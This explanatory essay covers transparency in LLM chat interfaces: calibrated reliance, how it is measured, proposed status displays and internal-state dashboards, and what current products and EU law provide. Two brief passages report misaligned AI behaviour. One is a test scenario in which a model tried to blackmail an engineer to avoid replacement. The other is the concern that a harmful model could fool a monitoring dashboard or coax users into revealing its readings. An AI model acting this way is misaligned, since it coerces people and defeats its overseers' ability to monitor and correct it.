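# Transparency in LLM interfaces: showing users what a system is for, what it is doing and why

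## Calibrated reliance and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to generate new text one small piece at a time. People use chatbots built on these models to draft documents, look up facts, write software and get advice on health, law or money. The chatbots' answers are fluent even when they are wrong. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) use "transparency" to mean whatever gives people an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, where it fails, how it works and how to control it. One proposal is for the interface to show, during use, what the system is for, what its limits are, what it is currently doing and why. Such a display succeeds if people then make better decisions about when to act on the system's output.

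*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six LLM-generated citations to cases that did not exist. Before the filing, someone had to choose between putting the citations in the brief and looking each one up. The text gave little help, because an invented citation has the same form as a real one. Looking everything up would have caught the error but taken some of the time the tool was meant to save. Discarding all of the output would have kept out the fake precedents but also lost any real ones.

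### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. The lawyers relied on the model when they filed its citations. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems, define trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because they have no time to engage it or have more confidence in manual control. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice anyway, having concluded that it is the best option available.

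Calibrated reliance, which many studies call appropriate reliance, means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The older literature on automation calls these misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit.

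Nobody achieves this perfectly, partly because of the kinds of errors systems make. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could learn to spot, from random ones, which do not. If all of a system's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever is right more often, the person or the system. Judging case by case helps only when something in the answer, or in what the interface shows with it, distinguishes bad answers from good ones.

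What would a person need to know in order to judge? Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds:

- Purpose is what the designers built the system for, and whether the present use falls within that intent.
- Process is how the system works, and whether that way of working suits the situation.
- Performance is how well it does, now and in the past.

For the lawyers, information about purpose would have covered whether the developer intended the chatbot for legal research. Information about process would have covered whether the citations came from a search of a legal database or were only plausible text generated by the model. Information about performance would have included a figure for how often its citations are real. People also infer one kind of information from another. For example, someone who knows that no database was searched can guess at the performance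 without seeing a figure. Lee and See add that trust based on only one kind of information tends to be more fragile than trust based on several.

They also distinguish ways trust can fail to match a system. They use "calibration" to mean whether the level of trust fits the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity concerns which part of the system a person trusts, and when. A user with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot to summarise a contract but not to find precedents. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls with the system's capability from one moment to the next. A user may judge a chatbot's average accuracy correctly and still not know which citations to check.

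### Where users can learn these things

Information about purpose, process and performance can reach a user in four places, and they differ in how closely they touch the decision.

Documentation, such as manuals and the system cards that developers publish with a model, is the furthest removed from the moment when users decide about an answer. It has room for detail on intended uses, training data and test results, but people read it at some other time, if they read it at all. Liao and Vaughan report that designers and analysts without training in machine learning can find standard documentation too technical and too long.

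A general warning is a notice, such as "AI can make mistakes", that is the same for every answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested one that asked readers to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem, placing it after every piece of advice, good or bad. Such a notice gives readers a little information about the system's performance (it makes errors) but none about the answer above it.

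Cues attached to individual answers, such as a confidence figure or a link to a source, do vary from one answer to the next. In another condition of the same experiment, Bo and colleagues coloured the words that the model had generated with low probability, using a stronger red for lower probabilities. Such cues can mislead, since a model may produce a false statement with high probability, but they could at least differ between a right answer and a wrong one.

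The last place is an indicator that updates during use. It matters most for agents, models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a file system. A line on the screen might show that the agent is searching the web, that it has opened a particular file, or that the task has moved outside the conditions the agent's developer tested. Such an indicator is meant to provide what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

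A general warning is the same for a true citation and a false one, so users have to tell them apart themselves. The warning may help by prompting users to check, which does separate good answers from bad, and Bo and colleagues saw signs of this in one of their two tasks. A simpler possibility is that the warning makes people warier of everything, so an experiment needs a way to distinguish the two effects.

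### The two-stage test

The usual way to measure reliance comes from research on how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used some form of this procedure. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw a classifier's prediction and could change their answers. They received a small bonus for every correct decision.

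Participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice because their final answer alone doesn't show whether the advice changed their mind. If a participant and the AI both call a fake review genuine, the advice may have talked the participant out of a correct judgment, or the participant may have believed the review was genuine all along. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the first answer and the advice agree. If the participant keeps an answer that matches the advice, nothing observable shows whom they relied on. If both were wrong and the participant then finds the right answer, the change is useful but isn't reliance.

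Two measures summarise the remaining four combinations:

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong)

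Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten report relative AI reliance and nine report relative self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same formulas to a task in which lay people choose a diagnosis of a cold, influenza or dengue.

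Bo and colleagues use nearly the same two measures, but they define self-reliance differently, which matters when comparing results. One of their tasks used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question had five options, so the person and the model could disagree and both be wrong. Schemmer's measure of self-reliance ignores such cases. Bo and colleagues include them, and count it as correct self-reliance when the person keeps their own wrong answer. They reason that switching would have gained nothing and that working through the problem oneself has some value. Such cases must have been common, since only 36% of first answers to these questions were right. A rise in their measure therefore need not mean that more people ended up with the right answer.

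Their other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar from photographs, needed a further definition of reliance, because people can follow advice part of the way. Someone who guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has moved half the distance. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people relied on it in 79.7% of trials. The figure falls to 60.7% if they must move more than half the distance, and to 32.7% if they must move nearly all of it.

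Both teams acknowledge a drawback of the test. Having to answer first makes people think, and may anchor them to their first answer. Many chatbot users ask before forming any view, so the procedure probably understates overreliance among them. Bo and colleagues defend it as a fair model of, say, a student who tries a problem and then checks with a chatbot. They argue that paid online participants who see the advice straight away have too little reason to engage with the question. The test also needs tasks with a known right answer, or at least a better one, whereas much of what people ask of LLMs has answers that are partly right or a matter of opinion. These drawbacks are tolerable when comparing one display with another, provided that the display would work in much the same way on people who had not answered first.

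### An invented example

Suppose, using figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, that people initially disagree with a chatbot's advice in 200 cases. In 100 of them the person is wrong and the advice is right, and in the other 100 the reverse is true.

In this example, people with no display switch from a wrong answer to right advice in 80 cases and keep their own right answer against wrong advice in 30, so they end up right 110 times. With a general warning that makes them warier of all advice, they switch in only 65 cases and keep their answer in 45, so the total is still 110. With a cue that helps them tell good advice from bad, they might switch in 80 cases and keep their answer in 55, for a total of 135.

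| | Switched to right advice (of 100) | Kept own right answer (of 100) | Right in the end (of 200) | Followed the advice, right or wrong (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 80 | 30 | 110 | 150 |
| General warning | 65 | 45 | 110 | 120 |
| Cue that separates good advice from bad | 80 | 55 | 135 | 125 |

The warning cut overreliance from 70 cases to 55 but increased underreliance by the same 15 cases, so it would have looked successful if only overreliance had been measured. Bo and colleagues describe the two underlying faults as misreliance, which is following advice at the wrong overall rate, and discrimination errors, which are failures to recognize when following advice would help. The warning changed the overall rate, but only the cue improved discrimination.

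"No display" and "warning" tie only because the cases are split evenly. If the advice were right in 160 of the 200 disagreements, and people switched and held firm at the same rates, the totals would be 140 with no display, 122 with the warning and 150 with the cue. If it were right in only 40, they would be 80, 98 and 120. Blanket caution therefore raises the total when the system is usually wrong and lowers it when the system is usually right, while the cue gives the highest total in both cases. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises the literature for conflating how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are, and here the same rates of reliance produce very different results.

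This also limits what an experiment's overall accuracy can show. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was right 86% of the time, but they chose a set of reviews on which it was right only half the time, so that they would see enough of both kinds of case. Bo and colleagues also gave right and wrong advice equally often on the LSAT questions. The two rates are a better guide than the accuracy scores to how people would use a more accurate chatbot, though people may well change how much they rely on a system as they learn how often it errs.

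It is safer to look at both rates than to combine them into one number, which can mislead. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means people don't distinguish good advice from bad. In the invented example, the ratio is 1.14 with no display, 1.18 with the warning and 1.78 with the cue, which ranks the three correctly. But a very alarming notice might lead people to switch to good advice in only 20 cases and hold firm against bad advice in 90. The ratio would then be 2.0, the highest of the four, even though people would be right 110 times, the same as with no display.

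A combined score can rise without a measurable gain in discrimination between correct and incorrect advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

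### Why trust ratings miss the difference

The last column of the table shows that even a complete record of how often people follow the advice would barely distinguish the two displays. People follow it 120 times with the warning and 125 times with the cue, but they are right 110 times in one condition and 135 in the other. A trust rating is an even less direct measure of reliance. It is usually a single judgment of the whole system, given at the end of a session, so it cannot show which answers the person was wary of.

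Schemmer and colleagues collected both kinds of data. Half of their participants saw only the classifier's verdict, while the other half also saw highlights on the words in the review that had most influenced it. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was barely statistically significant, while relative self-reliance changed little (71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it). Average trust, based on four statements rated on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a study that measured only trust would have found no effect. Participants who reported more trust also tended to switch to good advice more and resist bad advice less. Both associations were small, but they mean that a rise in trust can indicate both a gain and a loss in appropriate reliance.

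Self-reports are an imperfect measure of how much people rely on a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-rated reliance correlated only moderately with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Some studies have little choice but to use self-reports. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares an LLM chat interface with an ordinary dashboard that contains no AI. Because the two systems share no set of AI recommendations to accept or reject, the study measures participants' stated willingness to rely on each system in later tasks. This is evidence of acceptance, but it doesn't show whether participants would rely on the right answers.

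Trust ratings also depend on things unrelated to accuracy. Lee and See cite research in which cool colours and a balanced layout made an interface seem more trustworthy, and a formal photograph of the author did the same for a research article. Well-designed indicators could likewise raise trust even if nobody read them. Trust is still worth recording alongside behaviour, because people seldom use a system they distrust and so get little chance to find out when it works.

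## The case for showing purpose, limits and current action on screen

Some researchers want chatbots to show more than an answer and a fixed warning. Those in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, want status displays like those in vehicles and control rooms. Others want to show users readings taken from inside the model.

### Gentile's proposal

In *Exploring user interaction challenges with large language models*, an essay for a University of Toronto institute, Davide Gentile writes that automation used to run mostly out of sight but now converses with people. People tend to attribute intentions to anything that behaves like an agent, so a confident tone can make an answer seem authoritative, and users may accept it without examining it. Gentile adds that many people already ask AI systems for advice about money, health and relationships, even though some interfaces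 carry a warning.

Gentile considers a disclaimer such as "this tool may occasionally be incorrect" to be "deliberately vague" and clearly not enough to prevent misuse. Gentile argues that designers should instead state specifically, throughout use, what the tool can and cannot do for someone without technical training. The interface should also communicate "what it is doing and why at any given moment". Gentile wants all of this on the screen because almost no one will read a technical manual. The example to follow is the display in a car with automated driving, which can show the driver that the system has detected an obstacle and is avoiding it.

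The proposal combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- General warnings do not prevent misuse. An experiment would have to compare people who see a warning with people who don't, and count both overreliance and underreliance.
- Almost nobody reads the documentation. This is a matter of counting readers.
- Specific statements of purpose and limits improve decisions. If so, people who see them should rely less on the system outside its limits without relying less on it inside them.
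- Showing the current action and the reason for it helps people notice when something has gone wrong. If so, they should reject more wrong answers and go on accepting right ones.
- What works in a car will work in a conversation. For this to hold, driving displays must improve drivers' reliance in the first place, which is a matter for the driving experiments, and the effect must then carry over to chat.

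Gentile's essay contains little evidence for any of them. Surveys show that people consult chatbots about money despite a warning, but someone may ask a chatbot about a pension and then check every figure. The surveys do not measure how often people follow bad advice, or how often they would follow it without the warning.

In the driving comparison, Gentile expects the display to ensure users' confidence in the system's capabilities while teaching them its limitations. These aims can conflict. A driver who watches the car detect fifty obstacles in a row will probably feel more confident about the fifty-first, whether or not the system can detect it. By the standard of calibrated reliance, the display succeeds only if the driver's confidence also falls when it should.

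### Lost feedback

A stronger argument for showing the current action comes from what people lose when a machine takes over a task. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", one of which is that the more advanced an automated system becomes, the more may depend on the person supervising it. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) applies this to LLMs. People who once wrote a document or a program themselves now spend much of their time evaluating one that a model wrote, often with little idea of how it did so.

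Checking work is harder for someone who did not do it. Human factors researchers explain that passive monitoring weakens situational awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Vaithilingam and colleagues studied programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Some reported having no intuition about where a bug might be in code they had not written, and some gave up on the generated code altogether.

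Automation can also remove signals that nobody had thought of as information. When paper mills moved their operators into control rooms, the operators lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. In commercial aircraft, automatic propeller feathering, which turns the blades edge-on to reduce drag, removed a cue that an engine had shut down. Simkute and colleagues see a similar loss in programming. A programmer who looks up a problem on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow finds competing solutions and an argument about which is better, whereas Copilot supplied code without that argument. Someone who asks a chatbot a question instead of reading through search results also loses cues, such as the publisher and date of each page, which search results often show.

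Their remedy is continuous feedback, which they describe in more detail than Gentile does. They say users should be able to see which parts of their input the system is using, how it has interpreted them, how the output matches them and whether there are any errors. This responds to a complaint from programmers. In a survey by Liang and colleagues, the most common usability problem with AI programming assistants was not knowing which part of the user's code or comments the tool was relying on. By this standard, a line reading "Thinking..." is barely feedback, since it would look the same whether or not the system had interpreted the request correctly.

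Simkute and colleagues acknowledge that excessive or badly presented feedback can overwhelm people. When Weisz and colleagues showed programmers several alternative translations of the same code, frustration and mental demand rose. Monitoring is also tiring, and in the aviation research that the review covers, overloaded pilots made fewer checks. An interface with too much to watch could therefore increase overreliance. Simkute and colleagues recommend feedback that is "informative but non-intrusive" and that adapts to the user and the problem. This is in some tension with Gentile's wish for constant communication, and Gentile's own essay warns that automation creates new work for people, including monitoring it.

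Simkute and colleagues focus mainly on lost productivity, and they argue from older kinds of automation and from what users of AI tools said they lacked. This makes a good case that people are missing something, but it doesn't establish that supplying it would improve reliance. A display might help programmers finish sooner without helping them reject wrong code.

### Instruments for the model's internal state

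Ordinary software around the model could generate much of this feedback. For instance, the program that sends a search query can also display it. In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), the visualisation researchers Viégas and Wattenberg argue for instruments that go further. They first made this argument in *The System Model and the User Model* (2023), an essay prompted partly by widely reported unpleasant conversations with chatbots.

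Viégas and Wattenberg think a neural network with 100 billion parameters should have instruments, as other complicated machines do. "Cars have gas gauges," they write. "Ovens have thermometers." These instruments help people operate machines safely by showing their internal state. Viégas and Wattenberg don't want to replace conversation, which is very expressive, but they doubt that it is sufficient, because there may be facts about a system's internal processes that it "cannot or will not express". A display beside the conversation would not depend on the model's own account.

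The proposal requires something inside the network worth displaying. Viégas and Wattenberg hypothesise that neural networks learn "world models", which are interpretable internal representations of aspects of the world. The main support comes from probing, in which researchers look for, and often find, patterns in a network's activations (the numbers inside it while it processes text) that correspond to some concept. In many cases, altering such a pattern changes the output predictably, which suggests that the network uses it.

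Viégas and Wattenberg think two of these representations are likely to matter in almost any application. One is the User Model, the network's representation of the person it is talking to. They illustrate it with Portuguese, in which a speaker must often choose a grammatical gender for the person addressed. In one conversation about what to wear to a formal event, ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned a dress, then switched to feminine ones. An English speaker would not have seen this switch, although the same guess might have shaped the advice.

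The System Model is the network's representation of itself. Developers train language models on both fiction and non-fiction, and Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that some simple internal feature may indicate which of the two the model is producing. Seeing that feature would help readers judge how far to trust the text. Such a display, if it existed and worked, could have helped the lawyers who filed invented citations. Features related to deception, or to a negative judgement of the user, might deserve a warning light like a car's low-fuel light.

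Viégas and Wattenberg concede that the world-model hypothesis is controversial and that language models could plausibly be only a haphazard collection of statistics. They reply that partial models would be enough, since a few important readings could help even if the rest of the network stayed opaque. But the fuel gauge in their analogy is useful because it measures fuel accurately and every driver knows what an empty tank means. A reading for "fiction" would have to track false answers closely enough that people who heeded it made better decisions. Their other example, the Tesla touchscreen that shows the road as the car's system has inferred it, displays something that engineers deliberately built into the car. Nobody builds a fiction feature into a language model, so researchers have to find the pattern and name it, and they may name it wrongly.

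Viégas and Wattenberg expect that it will take extensive experiments to find out which readings are useful, and they give reasons for not showing everything. Showing the user's presumed gender may be relevant to a question about clothes, but automated guesses about gender cause problems. A programmer might be reassured or insulted to see the system's estimate of their skill.

Viégas and Wattenberg also raise two security objections. The first is that a malicious user could watch the readings while steering a chatbot towards harmful output. They answer that speedometers are worth having even though they tempt some drivers to speed. The second is that a harmful model might learn to fool the instrument, or persuade the user to describe the readings to it. They suggest further study and, if the problem proves important, a social norm against telling a system what its dashboard shows. That norm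 would be weak protection for a product with so many users. Working dashboards now exist, so at least some of these questions can be tested.

### A tax question

To compare the indicators, suppose that an employee who works from home asks a general chatbot whether they can deduct part of their rent from their taxes. In their country, self-employed people can do this but employees cannot. The chatbot finds a guide for freelancers and answers yes.

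| Indicator | What the screen might show | What the user could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General assistant for explaining and drafting. Not intended for deciding what goes on a tax return. | Use the answer to learn the terms, then confirm it with the tax authority or an accountant. |
| Limit | The answer depends on your country, the tax year and whether you are employed. You have not given these. | Supply the missing facts and ask again. |
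| Current action | Searching for "deduct rent working from home". Reading a guide for freelancers. | Stop the search, or direct it to the tax authority's website. |
| Reason | The guide allows the deduction for self-employed people, and the answer assumes that you are self-employed. | Correct the assumption. |

All four give the user something to do, but they differ in how well they help the user tell this wrong answer from a right one. If a self-employed person had asked the same question, the chatbot's "yes" would have been correct, and the purpose line would have been the same. For anyone who has already decided to ask about tax, that line works much like a general warning. It is useful for deciding which tasks to give the chatbot. The same person might reasonably let it draft a letter to the landlord but not fill in the tax return.

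The limit line depends on the question and on what the user has supplied. It would prompt both an employee and a self-employed person to add their employment status, and the chatbot could then give each of them a different answer. Users would benefit from this without having to distrust the system in general. The word "freelancers" in the action line is a clue to the error, but it helps only a user who notices it and knows that it matters.

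The reason line exposes the mistake directly, even to someone who didn't know that the rules treat the two groups differently. It is also the line that could do most harm. If the model produced its "yes" from patterns in its training data and composed the explanation afterwards, the displayed reason might be plausible but false, and the user would be more likely to act on the wrong answer. The line helps only if it is faithful, meaning that the displayed reason matches what produced the output. A dashboard of the kind that Viégas and Wattenberg propose would show the same assumption differently, through a reading from the model's activations indicating that it represents the user as self-employed.

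Gentile's proposal asks designers to list what the tool is and isn't good for, but with a general-purpose model they may not know. Liao and Vaughan point out that even a model's creators can't fully anticipate its capabilities before seeing how it handles a particular input, and that its behaviour may change with an update. People may also use one LLM-based search engine to plan a trip, research a report or write a poem, tasks that need very different degrees of accuracy. A permanent list would tend to be either vague or out of date. Stating the limit for the question at hand, as in the tax example, avoids this, but something has to recognise that the answer depends on employment status. In a general chatbot that would probably be the model itself, which may miss the same detail that makes its answer wrong.

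### What ChatGPT and Claude show in late 2026

The leading chat products already display some of this information. ChatGPT's standing notice is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", according to Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*. Gentile objects to this kind of disclaimer.

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, describes more specific limits, but on a help page. *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that a model's training data stops at a certain date, that it may fabricate quotations and references, and that it can express high confidence in a wrong answer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, takes the same approach. *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* advises users not to treat Claude as a "singular source of truth" and to scrutinise high-stakes advice. Users who never open these pages depend on the answer itself for any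 sign that it may be wrong. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit organisation that reviews technology for families, found that Claude can confidently give incorrect information with no signal that it needs verifying, and that turning on web search doesn't reliably solve this.

The screen shows the model's name, but mainly as a setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users choose a model and a thinking level, such as Instant or High. They can also choose "Latest", which currently means GPT-6.2 at most levels. The choice does not always determine which model answers. On the $200 Pro plan, ChatGPT automatically switches users to the older GPT-5.6 when they use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro.

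ChatGPT can also switch models because of what the user has written. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some paying users were angry, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that it was not particularly clear when the switches happened. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". OpenAI has since stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers from Instant to the slower reasoning mode, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) confirm that switching for safety remains.

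Both products come closest to showing the current action when they search the web. Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* describes an indicator that appears while Claude is searching, followed by an answer with citations. This matters more now that the newest version of Claude has no search switch and searches when that seems useful. ChatGPT may also search without being asked. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes citations users can open and a Sources button that lists further links.

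These displays show less about how the system has interpreted the question, which is the feedback Simkute and colleagues ask for. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more search queries and may draw on saved memories. If a vegan user in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones. OpenAI explains this on the help page but doesn't mention a way for the user to see the rewritten query. Timing has also become less clear. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools and add findings later, so the first lines on the screen may not reflect everything it finds.

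Memory is the clearest case of a product showing part of the reason for an answer. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a list of the past chats, saved memories and other items that helped to personalise a ChatGPT response (*Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can correct or delete some of these items, but the list may not show every factor that shaped the response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. When Claude searches past conversations, the search appears in the current chat as a tool call, according to Anthropic. Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, welcomed this design because users can see exactly when and how Claude consults earlier conversations.

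The companies' help pages describe on-screen displays for only two of the four kinds of information in the tax example, the current action and the reason, and both displays are partial. The pages mention no statement of purpose beside the conversation, and they list the specific limits only in the help pages themselves. The employee asking about rent would see the standing notice and, if the chatbot had searched, a link to the freelancers' guide. Opening the link might reveal the mistake. Otherwise, the employee would have no sign that the answer assumed they were self-employed, unless a summary of the model's reasoning mentioned it.

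## The cases for warnings, documentation and better models

There are serious arguments for a standing notice backed by a help page, though Gentile counts this as a failure. There are also arguments for leaving the interface as it is and improving the model instead.

### A notice that is never wrong

Unlike a cue about a single answer, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is always true. In the tax example, the reason line helped only if it matched what had produced the answer, and the limit line could have named employment status but missed the tax year. The general notice avoids these errors because it makes no claim about a particular answer. It takes almost no effort to add, suits every task people bring to a general-purpose model, and needs no revision when the developer updates the model.

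More specific cues carry the risk that users may stop checking unmarked answers, some of which are wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The interface marks 130 as doubtful, and 35 of those are wrong. The 870 unmarked answers contain the other 15 errors, an error rate of 1.7% compared with 5% overall. If users now check only the marked answers, those who used to check nothing catch 35 errors. Those who used to check everything make 870 fewer checks but miss 15 errors they would have caught before. The cue therefore harms only people who were already checking many answers.

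A warning might also work just by making users think about accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients, students and employees. It cites evidence that people in a cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Someone using an airline's chatbot to change a booking is thinking about the booking, and a notice could prompt them to consider whether the chatbot's answers are true. But general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies reviewed.

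An organisation's marketing may undermine the warnings it posts. Blanchard and colleagues point out that marketing a tool as reliable encourages customers to treat its output as already checked. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began a series of actions against deceptive claims about AI. One company, DoNotPay, had to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence, a claim that would have worked against any warning about possible mistakes.

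### What the law requires users to be told

Legislators have mostly required even more general notices. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page) has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The information must be clear and reach people by their first interaction.

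Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

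The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duties mainly as protection against impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud. *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, says the chatbot rule is also meant to avoid overreliance and calibrate trust in a system's outputs. The required notice is poorly suited to those purposes. Anyone who opens ChatGPT already knows that it is an AI system, and knowing this doesn't help them decide whether the answer about rent is right. The notice could matter more on a company's support page, where a customer might take the chatbot for an employee. Even there, it could lead the customer to trust the answer either less or more.

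California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default repeat the disclosure and suggest a break at least every three hours of continuing use, regardless of what the chatbot has said. Neither this law nor Article 50 requires even a notice that the system can make mistakes, like the one ChatGPT displays.

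### Documentation and the people who pass it on

The AI Act requires much more detail in documents than on screens, and more than would fit beside a chat box. Article 13 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess creditworthiness. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and the known circumstances that could create risks. The instructions must also describe the measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, report how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

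The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need in order to comply were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The regulation that postponed them also relaxed a duty to train staff. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, and now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

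Article 13's instructions are for "deployers", meaning organisations and individuals who use a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. An employer that buys a hiring tool is a deployer, but a person at home asking a chatbot about rent is not. Gentile's objection that almost no one reads manuals is much weaker here, because an employer needs only one careful reader, who can turn the instructions into a rule, a training session or a label for hundreds of colleagues who will never read them.

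Suppose a developer states in the instructions for a payroll assistant that they did not test it on people who live in one country and work in another. The employer could block questions from those employees, or have the interface show a warning when one of them asks. Whoever writes that warning needs the documentation to learn of the limit. In this case the documentation and the warning work together, and the only trade-off between them is how the developer divides their effort.

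For general chatbots, the nearest equivalent is the developer's system card. Ordinary users who never open it may still hear of its contents through journalists. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. It included a fictional test scenario in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and newspapers and broadcasters reported this within days. But journalists pass on only some of what a card contains. They have little reason to report an error rate for questions about tax, which would be more useful to the employee who asked about rent.

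How many people read the documents directly probably depends on the product. *On the Reading of Product Owner's Manuals* (Mehlenbacher, Wogalter and Laughery, 2002) links people's reported reading of manuals to the complexity of the product. If that carries over to chatbots, their users may be less likely to read the documents, because an empty text box looks simple. Self-reported reading is also weaker evidence than a record of what people opened.

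*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a chatbot can mislead a user even when it links to the correct policy. A passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction after travelling, but its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. The passenger relied on the answer, which gave no reason to check the linked page, and the airline refused the claim.

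### Fewer errors

Users don't need a warning, manual or indicator for a wrong answer they never see. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways organisations can reduce the errors that reach users. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up passages in a trusted collection of documents and the model bases its answer on them. The other is to have an employee review some answers before they go out.

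A simple calculation supports this approach. Suppose users follow 70% of the wrong answers from the earlier chatbot, which gets 50 answers in 1,000 wrong. That makes 35 harmful cases. A better model that makes only 5 errors would lead to 5 harmful cases even if users became so complacent that they followed every wrong answer. No plausible display could reduce harm that much with the old model. But the calculation assumes that people keep asking the same questions. If they respond to a more reliable chatbot by trusting it with their tax return as well as their letter to the landlord, each remaining error may do more harm.

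A better model also changes the purpose of a display. When nearly every answer is right, people who reject the chatbot's advice are usually making a mistake, so underreliance becomes the more common fault. A useful indicator would then mostly give people reasons to accept an answer and would only occasionally warn them about one.

The strongest evidence that good models are not enough comes from a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise. In it, 1,298 members of the public were given ten clinical scenarios and asked to identify a relevant condition and choose what to do next. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others used whatever they would normally use. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people working with them did so in less than 34.5%, which was no better than the people without them.

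At least 60 percentage points of accuracy were therefore lost between the model and the person's answer. More medical knowledge could have recovered little of that loss, since the models already had most of what they needed. They had more room to improve at choosing what to do next, where they scored only 56.3% alone and the people they assisted scored less than 44.2%. These models are now well behind the best available, and a newer one might reduce the loss by asking better questions, though that would be an improvement in the conversation and not just in the model's knowledge.

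### Easier checking and forced thinking

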